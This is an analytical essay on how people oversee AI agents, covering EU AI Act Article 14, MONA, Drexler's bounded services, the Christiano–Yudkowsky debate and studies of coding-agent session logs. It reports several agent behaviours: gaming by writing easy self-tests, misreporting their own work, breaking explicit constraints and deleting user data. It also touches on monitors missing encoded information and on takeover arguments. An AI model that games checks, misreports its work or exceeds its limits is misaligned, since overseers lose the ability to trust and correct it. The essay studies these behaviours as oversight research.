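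Mitchell and colleagues also think current agents make this kind of supervision very hard. Agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. Over time, people who rely on AI lose some of the skill and alertness they need to supervise it, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, some of it about chatbots and older automation, so we need separate evidence on how often people catch the errors of today's agents.

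Several of the remedies they propose divide the work into short pieces again. An agent could finish one logical unit and show all its changes together, and would need explicit approval before any consequential action. Others test or protect the reviewer. An employer could plant known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them, move people between tasks, or have them write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.

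The paper also describes how poor checking during use can damage training. If a developer treats users' approvals as evidence that the agent did well, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training makes the agent produce more of them. Users then find it harder to notice mistakes. One user's careless approval may therefore affect an agent that later works for someone else.

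### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What it supports |
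|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Error detection |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Error detection |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Error detection |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop | Power to act |

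Nothing in the list requires the system to ask people what they meant or to give them a way to tell it. The power to intervene could include correcting an instruction, but a provider could comply with a stop button alone. The overseer also doesn't have to be the principal. For certain biometric identification systems, paragraph 5 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This adds a second check for errors, and neither person has to know what the system's owner had in mind. Article 14 is therefore about detecting errors and having the power to act on them, and correcting instructions is at most optional.

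These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

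### Whether a short step is easy to check

Byrnes criticizes Karnofsky's version of process supervision and doesn't address Ought's. He first objected that hidden thinking produces each printed step, so calling the method process-based is "almost a shell game". He later concluded that Karnofsky's version doesn't require anyone to see the thinking. The AI could think for five hours unobserved, as long as it couldn't affect the outside world meanwhile. Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version solves one narrow problem, in which developers unknowingly reward small harmful acts because the acts get results, and the acts grow bolder.

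His stronger complaint is that checking a step can take too much work. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Since the AI is guided only by the auditor's verdict, the auditor has to be able to pick this email out of a thousand or a million similar ones as the one that moves the project forward. Byrnes thinks that could mean redoing much of the project. The email takes a minute to read, but checking it may be no easier than checking the whole design. This would correspond to the case in the ten-step job where the owner catches only 40% of bad steps, or fewer.

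Rohin Shah, a co-author of *MONA*, confirmed in the comments on the Farquhar and colleagues post that MONA is the same idea Byrnes had described. Another commenter worried that the method would produce agents that impress their judges but get nothing done. Shah replied that the overseer can see what the agent has done so far. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can approve going back at the next step and then approve the booking link. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. His reply is convincing for restaurant bookings, where anyone can recognise the right link, but much less so for steel bolts.

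Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems. But in their programming experiment the restriction improved the work. Ordinary agents wrote themselves easy tests and passed them, while MONA agents scored lower on their own tests and higher on tests the researchers had held back. How much the restriction hurts performance therefore depends on how far developers can trust the reward they would otherwise use. Designers would answer the aeroplane example if they could make each step meaningful on its own, as Stuhlmüller and Byun require, but the two researchers call this the fundamental problem of building such systems.

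Byrnes also worries about goal misgeneralization, where an AI learns an aim that fits its training but differs from the intended one. An AI that predicts an auditor's approval has to think about the future, because the auditor does. It might learn to aim for particular futures for their own sake, and act on that aim in a situation unlike any in training. Karnofsky replied that this seems noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA gives no guarantee, though reinforcement learning would not reward such behaviour. Byrnes assumes a particular design for future AI and warns that his argument may not apply to language models. If he is right, training offers the least protection in unfamiliar situations, and nobody would be there to stop an unattended agent.

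### Knowing what was wanted

A checker needs a standard to notice an error, so defenders of specification repair can object that saying what was meant must come first. But the standard can be written down, and a colleague can then use it without the owner. Even a stranger can see that a file won't open. The checker needs to know, or ask, what the owner had in mind only when the written instruction has a gap.

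Having the standard is also not enough to catch mistakes. In the loan experiment, the monitor had the rule that the summaries must not reveal nationality, and it read every word of them, but it still missed the code. A better instruction would not have helped, because the monitor needed to be better at detecting violations.

### Removing each kind of help

If a driver follows every route on the screen without judging it, tool AI protects nobody. A driver who can judge routes can refuse to drive onto a closed bridge, even if she can't explain where she wants to go. Similarly, the supervision that Mitchell and colleagues want and Article 14 both lose their purpose if the person can't recognise a problem, but they keep most of their value even if the person can only stop the system or reverse what it did.

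Process supervision is harder to divide between the two reasons, because a trainer who marks a step as bad both catches a mistake and teaches the AI what a good step looks like. Trainers who could grade steps but not demonstrate or explain them would probably need more examples, but without anyone or anything to judge the steps, there would be nothing to train on.

In the MONA experiment, both groups of agents had the same monitor, with the same blind spot, and differed only in how far ahead training gave them credit, so the improvement came from the short horizon, not from better checking. MONA still needs an overseer who can recognise a bad single step, but its protection against longer schemes works even if nobody would have caught them. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that short tasks are safer because a person can check them.

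## The case that short tasks can be safe with nobody present

Keeping tasks short might also protect people once an AI is at work. If the shop owner sets one small job and goes home, the limits on the job may leave little room for harm, or the agent may be able to predict what she would have said. These arguments are separate, because tight enough limits would work even if the agent knew nothing about her, and an agent that could predict her perfectly would hardly need limits.

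### Services with an end

The argument from limits owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from what AI systems do today, which is perform tasks for people, rather than from the single mind rationally pursuing a goal that studies of superintelligence usually imagine. In his model, comprehensive AI services, many such systems together could match the abilities of that imagined mind. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. These bounds give a service a stopping point that an open-ended agent lacks.

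In slides for a workshop that January, Drexler (2019) wrote that by default an agent seeks resources and autonomy, while a service seeks to complete its task. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described today's systems as doing "something that someone supposedly wants in bounded time with bounded resources". As "supposedly" implies, a service may misread what the person wants, so the limits on time and resources have to keep people safe even when it does the wrong thing.

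A deadline can remove a reason to cause trouble. As an invented example, suppose an agent could double its speed by breaking into a second computer, which would take three hours. With four hours of work left, breaking in would make it finish after five hours, so an agent whose only goal is to finish soon has no reason to do it. With a hundred hours left, breaking in would let it finish after 53. But the protection shrinks as agents get better at breaking in. If breaking in took six minutes, it would save time on any job longer than twelve minutes.

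This reasoning also assumes that the agent cares only about the current task. If training has given it a longer-term aim, it still has that aim during a five-minute task. *Chaining the evil genie* offers an argument that applies even then. Taking over the world requires a certain level of ability, and a higher level if the AI is constrained. Designers can keep adding constraints, and a short deadline could be one, until the required level is far higher than it would be without them. Since more capable AIs are harder to build, an early one is much more likely to fall below that level than above it.

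The argument is persuasive for early systems if the constraints hold, but less so for later ones. It also covers only takeover, and an agent far too weak to take over can still archive the wrong customers.

For the shop, a time limit is not enough, because an agent needs only seconds to tell every customer that their account is closed. The owner has to limit what the agent can change. She could let it archive at most fifty customers a night, give it no access to email, and keep archived records for a month. In the earlier invented figures, the agent failed 44% of the time with nobody present, and these limits don't make it more reliable. But it can now wrongly archive at most fifty records a night, and she can restore them if she notices the mistake within the month. She doesn't have to catch it while the agent is working. The job would take longer, since archiving 2,000 inactive customers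 would take forty nights.

### Short tasks handed out by another AI

Suppose the owner tells a coordinating AI to tidy up the customer records overnight. It decides to archive inactive customers, which it takes to mean those with no recent login, and divides the job among other AIs. One lists the customers who match, another archives them, and a third cancels their standing orders. Each finishes in five minutes, stays within its limits and does exactly what the coordinator asked. But Ben orders by phone every week and has no recent login, so by morning they have archived his account and cancelled his delivery.

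Arbital's task-directed design requires people to give the orders, which rules this chain out. LessWrong's definition of a service doesn't restrict who gives the orders, so every link in the chain counts as a service.

Harm can add up across the chain. If each archiving task may touch fifty customers, a hundred such tasks may touch 5,000. Giving each service only a short task also doesn't remove the coordinator's reason to plan ahead. A service with one hour of work gains nothing by spending three hours breaking into a second computer, but a coordinator with a hundred hours of work to hand out does. It can even assign the break-in as a three-hour task with a clear end and a small budget.

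The chain matters to Drexler's model because the model depends on combining services, including services that develop new ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which restates the model for large language models, he treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. He suggests understanding such systems through their structures, relationships and development processes. A designer using this approach could limit the system as a whole. The shop's system might be limited to archiving fifty customers a night, however many services took part, and the coordinator might have no way to obtain new access. The argument from limits still holds in that case, but it requires the whole night's work to be small, not just each service's task.

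When tasks build on one another, much of the safety of short tasks comes from the person who returns between them. Suppose a chain has twenty tasks, each with a 2% chance of introducing an error that spoils its own result and every later one. If nobody looks until the end, an average of 3.7 tasks go wrong. If the person returns after every fifth task and always finds and removes any error, the average falls to 1.2. The tasks are equally short in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from her finding and removing errors.

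### Predicting what the person would say

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was the critic who suggested in Arbital's discussion of task-directed AGI that an AI could predict most of a person's answers. Some copies of the discussion omit names and dates, but Christiano had made his two main claims by 31 December 2015, when Yudkowsky (2015) quoted them in a signed reply.

Christiano complained that consulting a person about every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. If people need advice from AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems need further decisions from people, the number of decisions can grow exponentially. If each decision required three more, the fifth round alone would need 243.

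Christiano therefore imagined starting with an AI that behaves safely when it consults a person, and deriving a second version from it. Whenever the original would ask the person something or give them a chance to intervene, the second version usually predicts their response and continues as if they had given it. It consults them only with a small probability. Christiano calls this a pseudo-genie, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "genie" for an AI that carries out orders.

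Christiano's weak claim is that the predicting version fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the consulting version would fail catastrophically too. If every prediction is right, both versions receive the same responses and should act the same way. He admits that this may seem irrelevant, because even the best predictor is sometimes wrong.

Christiano's strong claim addresses those errors. He argues that if the person behaves sensibly, the predicting version fails catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or if the consulting version would fail too. Small errors would then not cause a catastrophe on their own. He sets aside one exception, an AI that expects to be in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person.

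In an essay on Arbital, Christiano explains why he expects small errors to be harmless. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. He compares the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a huge crater of behaviours that are good enough. An AI anywhere in the crater will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, so it can correct its course later. Ryan Carey, commenting on the essay, accepted this for actions that people ordinarily take. But an AI that searches for the highest-scoring action may find an extreme one, unlike anything people do, where a small error in the score is disastrous.

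### Ten barrels and a rare remark

Yudkowsky accepts the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong". One worry is that the real person hasn't experienced the simulated consultations. If the agent predicts its owner's answers to 99 questions and then asks her the hundredth, she has no memory of the other 99 and may answer differently than she would if she had dealt with them all.

His main objection to the strong claim is that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still be reasonable on the evidence the AI has. He imagines ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, but it holds white balls, and the human objects that red is nothing like white. If every proportion of red barrels was equally likely to begin with, Laplace's rule of succession gives the AI's prediction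 a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, of being right. Because Christiano's system consults the person at random, it is no more likely to ask about this barrel than about any other.

For Yudkowsky, the barrels stand for the parts of human judgement that past answers don't fully determine, and he calls such cases the reason to keep people involved. Suppose the shop's owner has approved nine lists of customers in a row, and the tenth includes a school that she knows has closed for a year of building work. Her objection to archiving the school would be error detection, or specification repair if she had privately decided never to archive schools. The agent can't foresee either reason.

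Yudkowsky's other example is an important remark that a person would make at least once in a hundred rounds of commands. The remark is unlikely in any single round, so a system that always predicts the most likely response never predicts it, and its absence from all hundred rounds is catastrophic. If a real person had an independent 1% chance of making the remark in each round, they would have a 63% chance of making it within a hundred rounds and a 99% chance within five hundred. The system would still be right in about 99% of rounds. Predicting the remark at random 1% of the time would correct its frequency, but the remark would usually come at the wrong moment.

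Yudkowsky expects Christiano to reply that after 99 silent rounds the person would be very likely to speak, so predicting silence again would be a large and noticeable error. Yudkowsky answers that a system with only partial knowledge of people might make that error anyway. The decline may also be gradual, spread over a million simulated rounds with no final one.

Yudkowsky raises a similar possibility about checking. A person might get ten chances to spot a problem, each from a different angle. If they had an independent 40% chance of spotting it each time, they would probably miss it on any single check but would catch it 99% of the time overall. He thinks this exact case is unlikely, because someone who misses a problem on one check tends to miss it on the others. If so, the consulting version would probably fail too.

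### What the two men disagree about

Christiano argues that anyone who can build an AI that works well with human involvement can also build one that needs very little involvement, given good enough predictions of people. Yudkowsky mostly agrees, if "good enough" means actually accurate, not just reasonable given past data. He thinks that converting a safe AI with reliable predictions of that kind into one that needs little involvement would take much less work than building the safe AI.

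They disagree about whether designers can expect such predictions. Yudkowsky doubts that most of the task-directed AIs people ought to build could make them reliably at the most critical moments. Some couldn't even try, such as the behaviorist genie, a design on Arbital that would understand the material world very well but model human minds only in very limited ways, or not at all. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI that avoids unnecessary effects and tells people about any large ones it expects, so that they can check. Such an AI might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run.

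Christiano doubts that this is easier, because he doesn't see how an AI could avoid harm without predicting what the user would call harm. His doubt counts against limits in general, since somebody has to decide which effects to limit. But an owner who caps the archive at fifty customers and gives the agent no access to email has made that decision herself, and the agent doesn't have to predict anything to stay within the cap.

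They also disagree about how much damage a wrong prediction does. Christiano expects most wrong predictions to cause ordinary, temporary mistakes. Yudkowsky compares a smarter-than-human AI to a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano says that which problems an AI can learn to handle is an empirical question. Yudkowsky worries that nobody will be able to answer that question before the answer matters, because if simple systems fail, more predictive power might still fix the problem, and if they succeed, the test may have been too similar to their training. He doesn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

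Both men wrote before today's large language models existed. Those models have learned from so much human writing that Christiano's easy cases, such as knowing that users don't want to die, now do look easy. This changes the barrels example less, because an agent can't learn from general reading what one shop owner knows about one school.

### Answers and objections

Christiano's system predicts what the person would say if asked and what they would do if given a chance to intervene, so it would replace both their answers and their objections. Answers are probably easier to predict than objections. By the time an agent has to decide whether "inactive" refers to logins or purchases, it has already noticed the ambiguity and has two possibilities to choose between. The owner's past choices may suggest which she would pick.

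To predict an objection, the agent has to work out what the owner would object to. If it can predict that she would say "That comparison is the wrong way round," it has already found the error without her. Imagining her reaction may prompt it to look again, but it still has to do the checking. Imagining her won't help if she would object because phone orders are in a separate spreadsheet that the agent has never heard of.

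An agent can predict some objections without knowing the owner well, though. It can guess, for example, that she would stop it from archiving 9,400 of her 10,000 customers. Christiano also suggests training a system to flag any instruction that a person would have a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. This works well for the rare remark, because the system no longer waits until an objection is the most likely response. But if a thousand actions each carry a 1% chance of objection, the system holds up about 990 harmless ones to prevent ten bad ones, and an absent owner can't release them. Flagging also doesn't solve the problem of the barrels, where the agent may have no reason to put the chance of an objection as high as 1%.

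Even an agent that predicted its owner's responses perfectly would check its work only as well as she does. Christiano says in his Arbital essay that AIs of this kind have only as much foresight as their users. If the owner approves long lists without reading them, the agent will correctly predict that she would approve. It could instead predict what she would say after studying the list for an hour. That might make it a better checker than she is on most nights, but she has given it few examples of such careful review to learn from.

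This reasoning applies to tasks of any length, but a short task needs fewer predictions. If each prediction has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of making no serious errors is 99% over ten predictions and only 37% over a thousand. A coordinator that hands out a thousand short tasks and predicts the owner's response to each has the same 37% chance, however quickly each task ends.

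## Whether the two kinds of help can be told apart in real sessions

Suppose the shop owner reads the agent's list before it archives anyone, and stops at a wedding planner who places one large order every two years. She had never thought about customers like that, but now she wants to keep this one. The agent made no mistake under the instruction she gave, and she couldn't have stated this wish earlier because she didn't have it until she saw the list.

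Cases like this support an objection to the distinction between saying what was meant and catching mistakes. A mistake is a departure from what someone wanted, so spotting one requires knowing what was wanted, and people often find out what they want by looking at results. On this view, a person who stays with an AI does only one thing: compare the work with what they want while both are still changing.

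### Criteria that change during review

This objection rests on a finding by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), who named it criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool that helps people write automatic tests for a language model's output. Nine professionals who used such models at work tried it on a prepared task, in which a model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria, the participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool then chose the tests that best matched their grades.

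The participants' criteria changed as they graded. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, and later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could take a name from a hashtag if it dropped the symbol, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

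Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. The evidence for "cannot" is weak, because the nine participants worked for only about an hour on somebody else's task and had little reason to think about hashtags beforehand. It is also unclear whether every change was a discovery about what the person wanted. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have been settling for what the model could do. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

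Later work has treated the finding as a starting point. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models a conversation in which the user's requirements grow from one turn to the next:

*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*ₜ

Here *I*ₜ is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn *t*, and the user can only ask for what is already in it. For example, someone who wants a poem about "an animal" realises after reading one about a dog that the animal should be a pet. Asking "What kind of animal?" at the start would not have helped, because they had no answer yet. Requirements can only be added in this model, so it leaves out people who drop or relax one, as happened with the proper nouns.

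People's standards can also change between sessions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tuned a system that generates research ideas to people's ratings from a first wave, then collected ratings of new ideas in a second. It used the change in a control idea's rating to measure how far standards had shifted, so that more generous rating wouldn't be mistaken for better ideas.

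### What has to change afterwards

The best reply to the objection is that the remedies differ. To keep the wedding planner, the owner has to give the agent a new rule, which checking the code could not have produced. If the date comparison is reversed, the agent has to fix the code, and her rule stays the same. One can therefore ask whether the work failed the standard she held before she looked. Archiving the wedding planner did not fail it, but the reversed comparison did. Archiving Ben failed it too, since she had meant purchases all along, although in that case she also has to explain what she meant.

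*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) compares tools for creative work with AI and finds that features that look alike on the screen often deal with different problems. Some help users discover preferences they haven't fully formed, some help them fill in details they have left open, and others help them express something they have already decided. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) similarly distinguishes finding the right question to ask of a set of documents from expressing that question clearly, and suggests that clear expression may be easier to automate.

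These are all divisions within specification repair, and they show that the objection is partly right. An owner who can answer her phone but can't see the list could still explain what "inactive" means, but she would probably never have thought of the wedding planner. Without seeing the work, she loses error detection and also the part of specification repair that depends on discovering what she wants. The two kinds of help are still distinct, because the poem about a dog had no mistake in it to catch, and someone who finds that a file won't open learns nothing about what they want.

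### Sorting 16,118 episodes

Records of real work are harder to sort than invented examples, because they contain what people typed, not the standard they had in mind. In the largest attempt, Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 coding-agent sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,639 public code repositories. A language model searched them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, then checked each one against the quoted evidence, which left 16,118 of the original 29,896 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

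The model then labelled what had gone wrong. An episode could have several labels, so the shares below add up to about 130%. The last column is an interpretation, because Tang and colleagues did not sort the episodes by the kind of help they needed.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Help it mainly called for |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Error detection |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Specification repair, once someone noticed |
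| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Error detection |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Error detection |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Error detection |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Either |
| Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.87% | Error detection |

The model classified the cause of about 74% of the broken constraints as a failure to follow a clear instruction, so most of the trouble seems to have needed somebody to catch a mistake. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. A developer who repeats that instruction isn't telling the agent anything new about what they want.

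Misreadings are harder to classify. In one session a developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, which revealed the misreading and also gave a strong hint about what the developer had meant. The model labeled an underspecified instruction as the cause of 44.10% of misreadings and 15.36% of all episodes. The estimated need for specification repair is therefore about 27% of episodes if one counts misreadings, but about 15% if one counts underspecified instructions, because agents also misread requests that were clear enough.

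The model could not determine the cause in 26.85% of episodes, and in about half of the episodes with faulty code or false reports.

A complaint can also add to the specification, so that repeating a mistake the agent should have known to avoid becomes a failure to follow what the developer said. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password, and the agent's changes destroyed the existing users' data. The developer complained, then found that the next set of changes would delete the user directory again. The model labelled the episode as breaking an explicit constraint, although it described the constraint as one the agent should have inferred. In the quoted messages, only the second attempt goes against anything the developer had said.

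One field in the data comes close to distinguishing the two kinds of help. The prompt in the study's appendix required the model to mark each episode as a failure of "instruction", of "intention", or both. An instruction failure meant the agent did not correctly do what the developer explicitly asked, and an intention failure meant it did not work out what the developer meant beyond the literal words. The paper reports no totals for this field. They would be very useful, though episodes marked "both" would still need sorting by hand.

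### Who put things right

Only 9.33% of the episodes ended in a visible fix. Of those, 91.49% needed the developer to push back first, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The study cannot establish how often agents catch their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected. If an agent found a reversed comparison and fixed it before anyone complained, the study would not count it.

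The figures do show that agents get some help from the computer in detecting errors. Agents corrected 20.21% of malformed commands and similar errors themselves, because the computer often reports such a failure at once, but no error message appears when an agent has chosen the wrong kind of pagination.

The mixture also depends on how people use the agent. Inside code editors, 17.65% of episodes were caused at least partly by an underspecified instruction, and 22.89% involved faulty code. For command-line agents, which people tend to use for broader delegated jobs, these shares were lower, at 11.15% and 8.49%, but the share involving broken constraints was higher, at 49.49% compared with 32.26% in editors. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of trouble fell, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of what remained. Both findings suggest that catching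 mistakes becomes relatively more important as people delegate more. The evidence is weak, because the two settings involve different agents and tasks, and models changed over the period.

### Why Claude stops and why people stop it

Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupted Claude Code in 500,000 cases, and why Claude itself stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. When Claude stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify vague or incomplete requests in 13%. It also stopped to ask for credentials or access (12%) or for approval (11%).

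Only the 13% is clearly specification repair. A choice between approaches may depend on what the user wants, such as whether archived customers should still get the newsletter. It may also be between two technical methods, where the user has no preference but might know that one won't work. Depending on how the 35% of stops that present such choices divides, repair in these two categories could account for between 13% and 48% of Claude's stops.

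The reasons for interruptions are even less clear. The largest category, at 32%, is providing missing technical context or corrections, which can include both kinds of help. Another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through, which is specification repair. Repair could therefore account for anywhere from 5% of interruptions, if the whole 32% were caught mistakes, to 37%, if it were all users explaining what they wanted. In the second case, there might be almost no error detection left. Anthropic's figures therefore do not establish which kind of help people give more often when they interrupt.

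People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action in advance. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who disliked the tool presumably left before their 750th session. The data also don't show whether users interrupted more because they noticed more mistakes or because they changed their instructions more often.

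### What counts as a correction

A newer study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask a question in only 1.4% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, which is the opposite of what Anthropic had found. The two studies had different groups of users and may also have counted these stops differently. *SWE-chat* illustrates them with a special tool for asking questions, while Anthropic looked at completed turns of every kind.

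Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three kinds. In a failure report, the person says that something doesn't work ("I get a 404 now"), which is clearly error detection. In a rejection, the person refuses or reverses the work without explaining what was wrong ("undo that"). This uses their power to stop the work, but it may not show whether the agent misread them or made a mistake. A correction is more specific, but it again mixes the two kinds of help, because its definition covers missing context, factual errors, misunderstandings and changes of requirements.

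An AI also classified the user's behaviour in each session. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. "Mind changers", who change the goal itself, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the code the user kept, and 8.0% of the others. This is evidence against a strong version of the objection, that people's wishes keep changing as they see results. It is less evidence against a weaker version, because criteria drift happened in the details, and a nitpicker may have discovered a detail only a moment before asking for it.

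For tasks on the web, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked people directly. They had 20 participants each carry out 20 tasks alongside an agent. Half were set tasks, such as looking up the trade-in value of a video game, and participants chose the rest. The resulting dataset of 400 tasks is called CowCorpus. Afterwards, participants gave three main reasons for stepping in:

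- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop.
- The agent's actions didn't match their preferences.
- The website was too awkward for the agent, for example because it had a complicated menu or a test to keep out bots.

The preference category includes a clear case of discovery. People asked the agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned a brand only after they saw that the agent was about to choose the wrong one. But the category also includes agents that ignored a stated limit, such as shoes "under $100", which Tang and colleagues would call breaking an explicit constraint. The same event counts as a preference in one study and a failure to follow instructions in the other, so adding their category counts together would be misleading.

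Huq and colleagues also found four styles of working. Some people rarely stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the job themselves, some stepped in often and traded control back and forth, and some made brief early corrections and handed the task back. A person's style affects what a record can show. Someone who takes over and picks the right toothpaste solves the problem without telling the agent whether it misunderstood the request or made a mistake.

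The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether, but not why, the user would intervene. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. An agent can therefore learn when to stop without separating the two kinds of help, which is perhaps the strongest practical point for the objection. Once it has stopped, though, it still has to decide whether to ask what the user wants or show its work for checking.

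### What the logs leave out

A log of complaints contains only the problems that users noticed and reported. Suppose agents misread 100 requests and make 100 execution errors. If users notice 80 of the misreadings and 40 of the errors, misreadings will seem twice as common. If users then fix half of those 40 errors themselves without reporting them, the log will contain 80 misreadings and 20 errors. These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way. Measuring it requires controlled tests in which researchers know which problems are present.

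Tang and colleagues warn that developers often repair small code errors in the editor without mentioning them, but tend to complain when the agent breaks a constraint. The study's figures may therefore understate faulty code in particular. Developers who give up on an agent's work entirely may never save the session, so SWE-chat may miss those cases. The two studies are also not independent, because Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

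AI systems also assigned most of the labels. When labelling causes, Tang and colleagues' two human annotators agreed 65% of the time, and the model matched their final answer in 72% of cases. In SWE-chat, the model that labelled pushback was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback, but only 67% of the time when it also had to name the kind. Human annotators agreed on the kind in 89% of cases, so a better model might label the same messages more accurately. But even a perfect annotator could not tell from the log whether a developer who typed "not like that" had wanted something different from the start. A researcher would have to ask the developer soon afterwards, and seeing the result might already have changed the developer's memory of what they wanted.

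## Whether the meaning can be settled before the person leaves

Suppose the shop owner goes home at six and leaves the agent to archive the inactive customers overnight. If they settle what she meant before she goes, she doesn't need to stay to clarify or correct her instructions.

Settling the meaning before the owner leaves works only if each gap in her instruction meets three conditions. The agent has to notice the gap, and it won't if it is sure that "inactive" refers to logins. The owner has to know the answer, but she had no view about the wedding planner until she saw the name on a list. The gap also has to be visible before she leaves at six. If the agent finds at midnight that some accounts belong to two people, it is too late to ask her whose purchases count.

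Many gaps can stay open even if each condition usually holds. If each of the three conditions holds for 80% of gaps, independently of the others, the owner will settle about 51% of the gaps before she leaves. If her instruction has four gaps, she has about a 7% chance of settling them all.

### One hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request, looks through the accompanying files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. The client is a language model that has the complete requirements but reveals only what the agent asks about. When the agent decides it is ready, the conversation ends and the agent builds the software alone. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance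 test.

To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues ran two inexpensive models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, on the same 100 tasks under three conditions.

| What the agent had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request, with no questions | 6% | 5% |
| The incomplete request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

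Asking recovered 62% of what Luna had lost to missing information and just over half of what Flash had lost. Complete requirements would have added another 26 points for Luna and 32 for Flash.

The remaining 25% and 29% of tasks failed with nothing left unsaid. Most of these failures were probably execution errors, because both models scored above 93% in a separate test that had them explain the complete requirements. In one failed run with questions, for example, Luna correctly stated that the program should reject malformed historical data but accept an empty history. Its code then converted every input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty history. A client answering questions could not have prevented this, but somebody testing the program might have caught it.

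The scoring makes missing information look especially harmful. The tests run each program in a fixed way, so an agent that guesses a different input format can fail even if a real client would have accepted its choice. An agent also fails the whole task if it misses one requirement. After asking questions, Luna met 83% of the requirements but passed only 49% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% after asking. Li and colleagues compared the three conditions only for Luna and Flash, so it is unclear how much of Astra's 33% failure rate comes from missing information.

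The simulated client was also unusually reliable, because a second model checked every reply against the requirements before the agent saw it. A shop owner answering questions on her way out would not have this check, which corrected about 260 of the 4,418 replies.

### Questions the agents did not ask

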